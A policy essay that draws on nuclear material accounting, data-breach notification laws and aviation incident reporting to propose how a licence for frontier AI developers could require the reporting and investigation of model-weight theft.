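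The proposed changes on cyberattacks are less reassuring for anyone who wants to copy the system. eCFR's *Cyber security event notifications* gives licensees one hour to report a cyberattack that harmed safety or security functions. According to the NRC, no licensee has ever filed a report under that section, because companies have used the general safety and security procedures instead. The proposal would require them to use those procedures, which would generally give them eight hours to report an attack that impaired security equipment. Although nuclear regulation has a long record on missing material, it offers AI regulators very little experience with reports of digital intrusions.

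The NRC's treatment of classified information is the closest match for weights, since a thief can copy a document and leave the original in place. Under the proposal, a licensee would have to report any actual or suspected loss or compromise within one hour of discovery and follow up in writing within 48 hours. If it concluded that nothing had been compromised, it would have 48 hours to document that conclusion. A licence for frontier training could use almost the same terms, which, unlike a material inventory, don't depend on anything being missing after a theft.

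None of this is final. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), a tracker last updated on 6 July, gives 11 January 2027 as the planned date for the final security rule. The NRC does not appear to have issued the rule early. If it keeps to that date and its proposed timetable, licensees will have until about 10 July 2027 to comply. The tracker also lists 31 December 2026 for a revision of the radiation-protection rules, so the deadlines for reporting lost medical and industrial material could change too. An amendment of 30 March 2026 is already in force, but it seems mainly to have adapted the reporting rules to a new type of reactor licence.

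A one-hour reporting deadline is useful only if someone competent is there to take the report. The NRC has a centre that takes calls day and night, and inspectors who know the sites. But it is losing staff faster than usual, and the White House's 2027 budget plan would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. An NRC commissioner told Congress that the people leaving were the most experienced. A new licensing body for AI would have to build such a centre from scratch.

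### How material accounting works

Reporting rules deal with losses that a licensee has noticed. Material accounting is the method for noticing them. At regular intervals a plant closes its books, measures everything on site and calculates:

inventory difference = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

If every measurement were perfect and nothing had gone missing, the difference between a plant's recorded and measured uranium would be zero. In practice, scales drift, samples vary, and uranium sticks to the inside of pipes, so the plant compares the difference with the error it expects from its instruments.

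A hypothetical plant starts the period with 500 kg of uranium, receives 220 kg, ships 310 kg, and measures 408.5 kg at the end. The inventory difference is 500 + 220 − 310 − 408.5 = 1.5 kg. If each of the four figures has a standard error of 0.2 kg and the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the four squared errors, or √(4 × 0.2²) = 0.4 kg.

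The plant has set its alarm at three standard errors, which is 1.2 kg, so a difference of 1.5 kg sets it off. Managers stop shipments, check the container seals and weigh the stock again. They find 1.4 kg of uranium dust in a ventilation filter that nobody had counted. With the dust included, the closing stock is 409.9 kg and the difference is 0.1 kg, well within the expected error. The alarm was false in that nobody had stolen anything, but because of it the plant found uranium it had lost track of.

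A lower threshold would catch smaller thefts but produce more false alarms. The next table assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution.

| Uranium actually stolen | Chance of an alarm at 0.8 kg | Chance of an alarm at 1.2 kg |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 kg | 23% | 4% |
| 1.2 kg | 84% | 50% |
| 2.0 kg | 99.9% | 98% |

If 50 such plants each closed their books twice a year, the lower threshold would cause about two false alarms a year across all of them, and the higher one about one every seven years. But with the higher threshold, a thief who took half a kilogram would usually escape notice, and one who did so in ten successive periods would have 5 kg.

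Adding up the differences over time helps catch that thief. Each period's closing stock is the next period's opening stock, so most of the errors in measuring stock cancel out, and over ten periods the standard error of the total is only about 0.9 kg. A missing 5 kg would stand out. But this works only if the errors are random. A scale that always reads slightly high can hide a steady theft or show a loss that never happened.

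### Apollo and Millstone

The most notorious American inventory difference arose at Apollo, Pennsylvania, where the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) made fuel from highly enriched uranium, much of it government-owned. In 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, could not account for about 93 kg of the uranium. International inspectors treat 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, so the missing material might have been enough for three.

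The commission found no evidence of theft and thought the uranium had probably been lost in processing. It made NUMEC pay roughly $1 million for the missing material but let the company keep operating. Some CIA officials came to believe the uranium had gone to Israel's weapons programme. NUMEC's president, Zalman Shapiro, denied any diversion. The FBI investigated him for years, but prosecutors never charged anyone. Congress's auditors later concluded that the agencies might have settled the matter if they had worked together promptly.

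Process losses at Apollo could be large. Under a later owner, the plant recorded another difference of about 90 kg in the mid-1970s, and investigators traced more than half of it to causes such as contaminated work clothes, floors and equipment. This makes an innocent explanation for the earlier loss more believable but does not prove it, since the accounts showed only how much uranium was missing.

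NUMEC also shows the weakness of holding a company only financially liable for a loss. The commission then relied heavily on the uranium's price to make companies look after it. A bill of about $1 million was serious for a small company, but it reflected the uranium's value as fuel. For weights, too, the developer's commercial loss may be far smaller than the danger to everybody else. The commission tightened its controls in the following years, partly because of the loss at Apollo.

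The other case involved much less material. In November 2000, staff preparing to decommission Unit 1 of the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut could not find two spent fuel rods. Workers had removed the rods from a fuel assembly in 1972, and records last showed them in the storage pool around 1980. Nobody has found the rods, and after a long search the company concluded that it had probably shipped them by mistake to a disposal site for low-level waste. Investigators found no sign of theft, which would have been hard because spent fuel is intensely radioactive.

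In 2002 the NRC proposed a $288,000 fine over the Millstone rods. It did not need to show that anyone had stolen them, because failing to keep track of them was itself a violation. A licence for frontier training could likewise penalise a developer that cannot account for its copies, whether or not any were stolen. A short reporting deadline achieves little on its own. At Millstone, the company's duty to report began only when it discovered the problem, some 20 years after the records had gone wrong.

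### Where the comparison fails

Material accounting cannot detect the theft of weights. Suppose a developer starts the month with 12 authorised copies of a model, makes three more, deletes one and counts 14 at the end. The difference is 12 + 3 − 1 − 14 = 0. If an intruder copied the file during the month, the difference would still be zero because all 14 authorised copies are where they should be, and the developer would be falsely reassured.

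A developer could instead add up all the data leaving its network, subtract the traffic it can explain, and investigate the rest. This is closer to nuclear practice, but ordinary business traffic is noisy enough to hide a theft. If a developer sends 40 terabytes a day and can explain 99% of it, the unexplained 1% is 400 gigabytes a day. An intruder could remove a two-terabyte model in five days without exceeding that usual gap. The same theft would take about six months over a one-megabit-per-second link, so an accounting rule would work best alongside a physical limit on the rate of outgoing data.

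Recovering stolen material is a large part of the nuclear response, but recovering stolen weights achieves little. The danger from stolen uranium is over once police return it and the amount matches what was missing. But a thief whose server is seized may have another copy of the weights, and examining the server can't rule that out. A report on stolen weights should therefore cover how they could be used instead of whether they have been recovered. Officials would need to know which version the thief has, whether the thief can decrypt it, and what it can do without the developer's safeguards.

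Stolen weights, unlike stolen plutonium, can also be copied. A thief who sells them to five buyers keeps the original, and each buyer can sell more copies, whereas 10 kg of plutonium divided among five buyers is still 10 kg. The number of people who can use the model may grow without limit, so a developer can hardly ever declare a stolen model accounted for and close the case.

The nuclear comparison is weaker on how long the danger lasts. Half of any quantity of uranium-235 will remain after about 700 million years, whereas a stolen model may be no better than a free one within months. Once developers have openly released models that are just as dangerous, there is little reason to keep tracking every copy of the stolen one. A licence could let the strictest duties lapse at that point, which no nuclear rule needs to do.

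The likely attacker also differs. The NRC describes its design-basis threat as focused on attackers who are not states, and American reactors do not have to withstand an attack by an enemy state. For the most capable models, foreign intelligence services are a central concern, and a rule that copied the nuclear standard without changing this part would leave them out.

### What a licence can borrow

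The nuclear rules best suited to model weights may be those for industrial and medical radioactive sources. The NRC keeps a national register of the more dangerous ones. According to the eCFR, anyone who makes, transfers, receives, dismantles or disposes of such a source must report the transaction by the end of the next business day, giving the source's serial number or other identifying details. Licensees must correct any error within five business days of discovering it, and they check their stock against the register every January.

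A register of weights could give each authorised copy an identifier and record its location, custodian, encryption status, and dates of creation and deletion. It would show investigators every place where a thief could have copied the weights and expose forgotten backups that nobody guards, but it would not reveal the thief's copy. The developer would have to check the register against what is actually on its machines, because errors could otherwise go unnoticed for years, as they did in the Millstone records.

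The details would need to fit the way AI companies work. A popular model may run on thousands of servers, and software adds and removes copies all day. Reporting each copy to the government by the next business day would be pointless. The developer could log those copies automatically and report only new sites, transfers to other companies and the results of a regular reconciliation. A complete list of locations would also help a thief, so the licensing body might hold only a summary and inspect the full register at the developer's premises.

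Two-person access carries over more directly. Armed forces apply it to nuclear weapons so that nobody is ever alone with one. Applied to weights, it would prevent any single employee from copying, decrypting or exporting the file. This would stop a lone insider, or an outsider who had taken over one employee's account. Software reads the weights far too often for two people to approve every use, but two people could approve the software and any change to it. The rule would not stop two employees who conspired, or an attacker who bypassed the approval system.

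The duty to report attempts may be the easiest part of the nuclear rules to borrow, and Moran's bill already contains a version of it. An attacker who fails at one company may try the next, and officials can warn the others only if the first company reports the attempt. A failed theft also reveals a weakness while the developer still has sole control of its model. AI companies probably face crude attacks every day, so reporting every one would be impractical. Nuclear sites avoid this problem by tying the duty to attempts at theft and at entry into protected areas. A licence could likewise exempt mass phishing emails but require a report when someone tries to enter the network that holds the weights.

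## The case for treating theft like a data breach

A nuclear licensee that cannot account for its material has broken the rules even if nobody stole any. Breach-notification law, which covers the theft of personal data and other attacks on computer systems, is more lenient because thieves sometimes rob even careful companies. Regulators can penalise a company for reporting late or protecting its data badly, but not for the theft itself. In 2021, for example, the Dutch data protection authority fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a breach 22 days late.

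No developer can stop every attacker, even at SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. A licence that made the loss itself an offence would therefore punish developers that had met every condition, and it would give every developer a reason not to report a theft. After a theft, officials mainly need the developer to tell them quickly what happened, and legislators wrote data breach laws to get that kind of information.

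Breach laws also suit the theft of weights because someone who steals a customer database copies it and leaves the original in place. Breach law has therefore never relied on counting what is missing or recovering it, which are the parts of the nuclear system that fail for weights.

Companies also know data breach laws well. American states have had them for more than 20 years, and large companies employ people who assess incidents and file the reports. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*, a guide for companies, advises that reporting duties work best and disrupt least when a company builds them into its existing procedures before an attack. A developer with European users already needs such a procedure for personal data and could add weights to it, whereas a national register of weights would have to start from nothing.

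### The main breach laws

California passed the first state breach law in 2002, which took effect in July 2003. Businesses and state agencies that hold computerised personal information must tell Californians when an unauthorised person has acquired it, or probably has. The original law banned unreasonable delay but set no fixed deadline, and it let the police postpone notification during an investigation. Since January 2026, companies have had 30 days to notify people.

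Every other state had passed a breach notification law by 2018. Many require notice whenever someone has probably acquired the data, while others require it only if harm is likely. Even the narrower laws can require notice before anyone is harmed, whereas California's condition for stolen weights requires an injury.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has separate rules for reporting a breach to the regulator and warning the people affected. Under Article 33, a company must report a breach to its national regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. The company can supply details in stages, but it must explain a late report. It must also record every breach, including those it decides not to report, so that the regulator can check its decisions. Under Article 34, the company must also warn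 the people affected if the risk to them is high, unless encryption or a similar measure made the data unintelligible to the thief. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to the regulator only for high-risk breaches.

The GDPR may already cover some thefts of weights. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, since someone may be able to extract that data from it. The developer of such a model might therefore have to report its theft to a regulator within 72 hours. But the report would concern the privacy of people in the training data, and the regulator would have no particular expertise in what a thief could do with the model.

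A second European law, the NIS2 Directive, deals with attacks on important services such as energy, transport and cloud computing. A company must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report one month after that notification. In the early warning, the company only has to say whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The authorities must then respond, within 24 hours if possible, and offer guidance if the company wants it. The directive's list of sectors includes running data centres but not developing AI models. The sequence would suit a theft of weights because officials could start work before the developer understood the attack.

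In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to disclose a cyberattack to investors within four business days of determining that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must make that determination without unreasonable delay. A theft that endangered the public but did not harm the company's finances might not count as material, and the rule would not cover a privately owned developer.

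The closest American model for a licence is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). Under its proposed rule, companies would have to report substantial incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. The rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026) reports that these organisations would have to keep records of a reported incident for two years and that CISA could issue subpoenas.

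None of this is in force yet. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and two later targets before it sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026. The rule was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

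CIRCIA could matter for weights because information technology is one of its 16 sectors and the proposal counts a substantial loss of confidentiality as a reportable incident. A large American developer might therefore have to report a theft even if the theft injured nobody. CISA may still narrow the rule. Companies complained that the proposed definition would flood the agency with reports of minor incidents and lead it to collect sensitive information from victims, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). A body that licensed only a handful of frontier developers would receive far fewer reports, but the information in them would be at least as sensitive.

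### Evidence from identity theft

Researchers have mostly judged breach laws by whether identity theft falls after a state adopts one. Because identity theft also changes for other reasons, they compare states that have a law with states that don't.

*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) illustrates the method with two states. Colorado adopted a notification law in 2006. Over the following year, reports of identity theft fell from 92.5 to 89 per 100,000 people in Colorado and rose from 83 to 87.5 in New Mexico, which had no law. If Colorado would otherwise have followed New Mexico's trend, the law prevented 3.5 + 4.5 = 8 reports per 100,000 people. One pair of states is weak evidence, so the published studies pool many states.

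*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) gives the best-known estimate of these laws' effect. It used consumer complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%. A working version put the reduction at 5.7% (95% confidence interval 1.7% to 9.8%) and found that stricter laws did no better than weaker ones. The team's first analysis, on data that ended in 2007, found a reduction of only about 2%, as Schneier reported at the time in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. The effect is probably real but modest, and its size depends on the years studied.

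Kesari extended the data to 2020 and estimated the effect of individual provisions. He compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted average of states that had not.

| Provision | Change in reports of identity theft |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −5.6% |
| Notice to a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed time limit for notice | −9.3% |
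| Notice of stolen encrypted data if the key was taken too | −11.5% |
| Right of consumers to sue | −3.4% |
| No exemption for breaches that the company considers low-risk | +4.9% |

The result on notifying regulators is the most relevant to a licence, because a licensee would also report to a public authority. Kesari concludes that it helps to inform organisations with more expertise and resources than the average consumer, although his method cannot show exactly how. He notes that an earlier Kansas City Fed study (2016) agreed about notifying regulators but linked time limits and encryption rules to more identity theft. His estimate for time limits needs particular caution because the artificial states matched the real ones much less closely before those limits took effect. All the figures count complaints, so they miss the many victims who never complain.

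Other research is less encouraging. In *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, Vaaler and Greenwood (2023) found no fall in the number of breaches or records exposed between 2005 and 2019. Identity theft fell up to 2010, but not over the whole period. Their breach count has a weakness, as Romanosky and colleagues had pointed out, because notification laws make companies disclose breaches they would once have hidden. The recorded number can therefore rise even as security improves. Researchers still disagree about whether the laws make companies more secure.

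### Attacks that companies hid

A reporting duty also fails if companies ignore it. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, a 2018 CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne, compares attacks that listed American companies disclosed between 2010 and 2015 with those that outsiders uncovered. A company's shares fell by an average of 0.72% in the month after it disclosed an attack, and by 3.56% in the month after outsiders discovered one it had hidden. This suggests that companies hid the more serious attacks. Investors may also have been reacting to the concealment, but the hidden attacks were also more serious when measured by the damage the companies reported and by the type and number of records stolen.

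One study estimated that managers disclosed an attack once investors already saw about a 40% chance that one had happened, and stayed silent when investors suspected less. Of the attacks that managers hid, the study could include only those that later came to light, and it predates the SEC's current rule. It also concerns disclosure to investors, and a company might be more willing to report confidentially to an authority.

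Even so, the finding is a warning for anyone who drafts a licence. People often discover that a customer database has been stolen when fraudulent charges appear or criminals offer the data for sale. A foreign intelligence service that uses a stolen model in private may leave no such signs, so outsiders would rarely put the chance of a theft anywhere near 40%. Companies would be most tempted to stay silent when the stolen model was most valuable to the thief.

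Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade shares on news of an undisclosed attack when state law clearly required them to report it than when reporting depended more on their judgement. A licence should therefore state which thefts must be reported, rather than borrow the SEC's materiality test, which leaves the company to decide first whether a theft is material.

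### People who cannot be warned

Breach notices exist largely so that people can protect themselves, for example by cancelling a card whose number was stolen. The company knows whom to notify because the names are in the stolen file. But nobody can list everyone a stolen model endangers. If a thief used one to help make a biological weapon, the victims could live anywhere, and they could do nothing useful with a notice.

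Personal notices have a mixed record even where they can help. Romanosky and colleagues report that after a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people offered free credit monitoring accepted it. They also cite a survey in which 44% of identity theft victims had ignored the notices.

Customers who paid for a version of the model trained on their own confidential documents are an exception, because whoever steals that version might be able to extract those documents. The developer knows who these customers are and should warn them directly, much as Article 34 of the GDPR requires for personal data.

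For everyone else, a licence would have to drop the letter to victims and keep the report to the regulator. This weakens the claim that breach law is tested, because the studies measured identity theft, which individuals and banks can limit once they know about it. The reduction they measured does not show that a warning would limit the harm from a stolen model. That depends largely on whether anyone else could use the warning.

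### Who could act on a notice

Government agencies could do the most with a notice of the theft. An intelligence service might recognise the attacker's methods or already be watching the server that received the file. Health officials who knew that the stolen model was good at biology could ask DNA synthesis companies to screen orders more carefully. The notice would therefore need to describe the break-in and also the model's tested capabilities, which no breach law requires.

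Other developers could check whether the same intruder had attacked them if they had technical details, such as the software flaw the intruder exploited or the supplier whose account it used. They would not need the victim's name. MeriTalk reports that CISA's current reporting form asks about attacks in a standard vocabulary so that analysts can spot connections between incidents. Under CIRCIA, CISA aims to use reports to help victims, find trends and tell other organisations how to protect themselves, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). The licensing body could remove trade secrets before passing on the details, and competitors would have less reason to distrust a warning that came from it.

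News that a model has been stolen is of little use by itself to the operator of a power grid or a hospital. But the developer still has its own copy, and can use it to find out what the thief will be able to do. If the model is good at finding flaws in software, the developer could run it on widely used programs and send the results to their maintainers, ideally before the thief finds the same flaws. The victim of a personal data breach has no comparable way to get ahead of the criminal. This advantage is limited because industrial equipment can take months to update, and a determined thief would need only one unfixed flaw.

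A general warning about a stolen model would give cloud companies little help in spotting a thief who rented their computers to run it. A two-terabyte model would fit on two servers with eight 192-gigabyte chips each, which have about three terabytes of memory in total, and many legitimate customers rent that much. The developer could supply a digital fingerprint of the file, but changing a single number in the weights would defeat it, and cloud companies often cannot see what their customers run. Specific leads from the investigation, such as an account or payment card the intruder had used, would be more useful. A state with its own data centres would not need to rent computers.

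Only a few parties are therefore worth notifying, and each needs different information. The licensing body should receive the full report and decide what to pass on. A developer that tried to warn everyone itself would lose time when it was busiest and have to decide which rivals to trust.

### What a public notice gives away

The thief would learn from a public announcement that the developer had noticed the theft. The thief could then move the copy, destroy evidence on servers that investigators were watching, or use the model sooner than planned. Other criminals and governments would learn that a stolen copy existed and might try to buy it. If an intelligence agency had discovered the theft, even the date of the announcement could help the thief work out how the agency did so.

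Breach law already allows for some of this. The SEC does not require a company to publish technical details that would hamper its response. The company can also delay its disclosure if the US Attorney General decides that publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay can last 30 days, then another 30, and in extraordinary cases a further 60 on national security grounds. Any delay beyond those 120 days would need an order from the SEC.

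Permanent secrecy would protect negligent developers, and officials who had failed to act on a report, from embarrassment. Members of Congress would still be asking companies by letter whether anyone has stolen their weights. A licence could require a confidential report first and a short public notice later, with a fixed limit on each delay so that officials had to justify any extension. The notice could give the developer's name, the approximate date and the general kind of danger without describing how the thief got in.

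A listed developer might face conflicting instructions, because the licensing body could ask for silence while the SEC required disclosure within four business days. Only the Attorney General could permit a delay. The licensing body would need an arrangement for requesting one immediately, or its secrecy rules would be of little use by the end of the first week.

### Relief for encrypted weights

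California's first breach law covered only unencrypted data. If a thief took both an encrypted file and its key, the company might not have had to tell anyone, even though the thief could read everything. Since 2017, California has also required companies to give notice if the thief probably has a key that would make the data readable. Kesari found that the same change in other states was associated with a larger fall in identity theft than any other provision.

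Some relief should apply to weights on the same terms. Good encryption should protect them for long enough, since it only has to hold until the model is obsolete, whereas a stolen national identity number can stay useful for a lifetime.

The hard part is showing that the key is safe. A thief may keep the file and come back for the key, or may already have bribed an employee for it. The developer can largely remove this danger by quickly re-encrypting its own copies with a new key and destroying every copy of the old one. Changing the key without destroying the old one would not help, because the old key would still open the thief's file. If an outside body holds the key, as under the model-locking proposal for AI chips, that body would have to confirm that nobody else had obtained it.

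Encryption protects weights only in storage or in transit. In an ordinary system, the chips need the weights in readable form to run the model, so an intruder on those machines may be able to copy them without touching the encrypted file. A developer would have a good claim to relief if its encrypted backup tapes disappeared from a van, but not if an intruder had controlled its live servers for a month.

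Relief should excuse the developer from the public notice and the wider warnings, but not from the report to the licensing body. Even the theft of an encrypted file shows that someone wanted the weights and got through at least one layer of security. If the developer later learned of evidence that the thief had the key, it would have to treat the case as a confirmed theft, with a new reporting deadline counted from that day.

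## The case for protected reports and independent investigation

A law that requires companies to report breaches cannot ensure that the reports are candid. If a regulator or claimant may later use a report in court, the company's lawyers will keep it as short as the law allows.

After a theft of weights, the developer has almost all the evidence: it keeps the access logs, controls the servers the intruder passed through, and employs the people who know which alarm went unanswered. Officials can't warn other developers about the weakness behind the theft unless the company explains what went wrong. The law should therefore bar the state from using the report against the company that files it. A separate body with no power to punish anyone should investigate the cause. The state gives up little by protecting the report, because a company that feared its report would be used against it would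 have left out the damaging parts.

Arnold and Llerena point out that while reporting stays almost entirely voluntary, developers that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. The case for protecting reports assumes that companies tell officials more when they have less to fear, which is plausible but needs evidence.

### How aviation protects reports

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and can suspend a pilot's licence, started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. It reasoned that more people would report if the agency that could punish them never saw their names, so by August it had arranged for NASA to receive the reports. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current terms.

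Anyone may report a hazard to NASA, including pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA stamps the strip that carries the reporter's name, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. It then deletes any details that could identify the people involved, and tells the FAA about urgent hazards without naming anyone. The FAA has promised not to ask for the reports.

The FAA may not use a report, or information derived from it, in an enforcement action. It can still prove a violation from other evidence, but it will then waive the penalty if the reporter meets four conditions:

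- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Suppose a pilot drifts into restricted airspace by mistake and radar records it. The FAA can use the radar data to find that she broke the rules. But if she has a clean record and NASA's receipt shows that she reported in time, the FAA will not fine her or suspend her licence.

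These protections do not cover crimes or accidents. NASA asks people not to submit reports of either, and forwards any it receives with the names attached. It sends reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and reports of accidents to the federal accident investigators, and informs the FAA in both cases.

Stealing weights is a crime, so a copy of this system would exclude it. The system would better suit lapses that come before a theft, such as an engineer leaving weights in unprotected storage over a weekend. Removing names from reports would also protect an engineer better than a licensee. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so officials could often guess which one had filed a report, and the company would have to rely on limits on how officials could use the report.

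### How aviation investigates accidents

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which Congress created, investigates aviation accidents and is independent of the FAA. Its investigators can enter the site, inspect records and compel witnesses to testify, and the airline must preserve the wreckage until they take charge of it. Airlines and manufacturers help gather the facts because they know the aircraft best, but they may not send lawyers to represent them in the investigation, and the NTSB alone decides the probable cause. It cannot fine anyone, but it makes recommendations, and under the U.S. Code (2011) the Secretary of Transportation must respond to those addressed to the department.

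Congress also kept the NTSB's conclusions out of damages suits. Under the U.S. Code, no part of an NTSB report on an accident can be used as evidence in a civil suit for damages over anything the report mentions. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) applies this ban to the report that gives the probable cause. It defines the investigator's factual report separately. A law firm's guide, *What Information From an NTSB Report Is Admissible Evidence in Court*, concludes that at most the factual parts are admissible.

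Courts sometimes struggle to draw that line. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*, a court in Washington State excluded an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it, despite the argument that facts from an investigation are admissible. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) also limits testimony by NTSB staff, partly to preserve the agency's impartiality. Without such limits, airlines would have a reason to fight over the wording of reports that might cost them millions.

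The ban covers only damages suits, so a regulator can still act on what the NTSB finds. Under a similar rule for AI developers, the licensing body could tighten a developer's security conditions after reading the investigator's report, while a customer who sued the developer would have to find other evidence.

### The use restriction in Moran's bill

The AI Incident Reporting Act, with its seven-day deadline, would protect reports more broadly. Under the text Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, or demand it through discovery, the process by which litigants obtain each other's documents. The protection would apply in civil, criminal and administrative cases and also cover material created for the "sole purpose" of preparing or submitting the report.

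The "sole purpose" test is narrow. Claimants and prosecutors could probably still obtain server logs, which exist whether or not anyone files a report, and any technical account of the break-in that also guided repairs, because it would have two purposes. The clause also protects only the developer, so prosecutors could use the report against the thief or a dishonest employee.

A separate clause would bar federal, state and local authorities from using the submitted information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. The word "regulate" would cause trouble in a licence. Read literally, it would mean that a licensing body that learned from a report that a developer kept no access logs could not use that information to require them.

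The bill then lists three things that the restriction would not affect.

**Reducing danger.** Any agency could use the information in a report to respond to, mitigate or prevent a risk to national security or public safety. Officials could warn other developers, look for the stolen copy and probably order a breached network offline. It is less clear whether they could impose a permanent duty to keep logs, which would prevent future thefts but also regulate the developer. A licence should settle this by letting officials use a report to impose protective conditions but not fines.

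**Enforcing the duty to report.** If a report shows that the developer discovered the theft a month before filing it, the Secretary of Commerce could use the report to prove that the developer filed late.

**Liability based on other evidence.** The developer, or anyone else, would remain liable for the underlying conduct if information obtained independently of the report could establish that liability. Otherwise a company could escape liability for its failings by listing them in a report. For example, if the report admitted that the access log was off for three months and an auditor later found the same gap in the server records, the Attorney General could not quote the report but could rely on the auditor's findings.

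"Independently" is difficult to apply because an official who has read the report knows where to look. The FAA's rule expressly covers information derived from a protected report, whereas Moran's bill does not use those words. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors who compel a witness to testify under immunity must later prove that their evidence came from a wholly independent source. The bill doesn't specify who would have to prove independence. Enforcement staff could avoid many disputes by sealing a copy of the evidence they already have before they see the report.

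The bill would also exempt reports from public records laws, and filing one would not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection. The Secretary could share reports with police and intelligence agencies, which would have to observe the same restrictions.

Moran's bill lacks two features of the aviation model. The Secretary of Commerce would both receive the reports and penalise companies that broke the reporting rules, with no neutral body like NASA in between. The Secretary could subpoena witnesses and records to enforce the reporting law, but nobody would have the NTSB's job of finding out why a theft succeeded.

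### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has tried something like an NTSB for computer attacks. President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order as an advisory body of officials and private experts within the Department of Homeland Security. It had no subpoena power. Its third inquiry concerned the theft of a secret that, like model weights, can be stolen by copying.

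In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. The hackers had a secret signing key that Microsoft used to certify that a user had logged in, so they could forge that certification. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it open almost any mailbox on the company's Exchange Online service.

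Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. But it stopped replacing such keys by hand that year after the process contributed to a major outage, and it had no automatic replacement system or alarm for old keys. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did because it had paid for extra logs and written its own alert. Microsoft then delayed contacting CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, until it could confirm more details. Protected early reports are meant to reduce this kind of hesitation.

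Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the hackers got the key, ranging from an insider stealing it when Microsoft created it to a quantum computer breaking the encryption. For each one, a team tried to prove that the theft had happened that way, that it no longer could, and that Microsoft would now detect it. Nine months later, the company still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key, because it lacked the relevant logs and other forensic data.

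Microsoft suspected a link to a 2021 intrusion in which the same group took over the account of an engineer who had joined the company through an acquisition. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a snapshot of a computer's memory after a failure, which the engineer's account could have opened. It soon realised it had never found a crash dump containing the key, and admitted this to the Board in November. When the Board asked about a public correction, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would disclose privileged legal information. It corrected the announcement in March 2024, as the Board was finishing its review.

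The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's "security culture was inadequate". It could conclude this without knowing how the hackers stole the key, because the key should not have been valid in 2023 and other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, an account of the inquiry, Board member Joyce (2024) adds that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to improve its security. Like the Board, a licensing body could judge a developer's security even if nobody ever learned how the thief got in.

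The Board found that Microsoft cooperated fully, so a subpoena might have added little. Investigators cannot obtain logs that a company never kept, whatever their legal powers. The Board advised cloud companies to log all access to such keys and to keep the logs for as long as a key is in use and at least two years afterwards, or ten years or more for some valuable logs. A licence could require the same logging and retention for model weights.

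On 20 January 2025, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees in an internal memo, which removed the Board's non-government members, according to Nextgov's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025). The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* reported that the Board was still investigating Salt Typhoon, a series of intrusions into telecommunications networks by attackers linked to China.

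That February, the nominee for deputy secretary told senators that the department would re-establish the Board "at the right time", according to Cybersecurity Dive. Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, urged the administration to improve on the original design while the Board's future was still undecided. No new board appears to have started work since. Because Congress had not written the Board into law, a departmental memo could dismiss all its members. A body that investigates weight thefts would need its own statute and budget.

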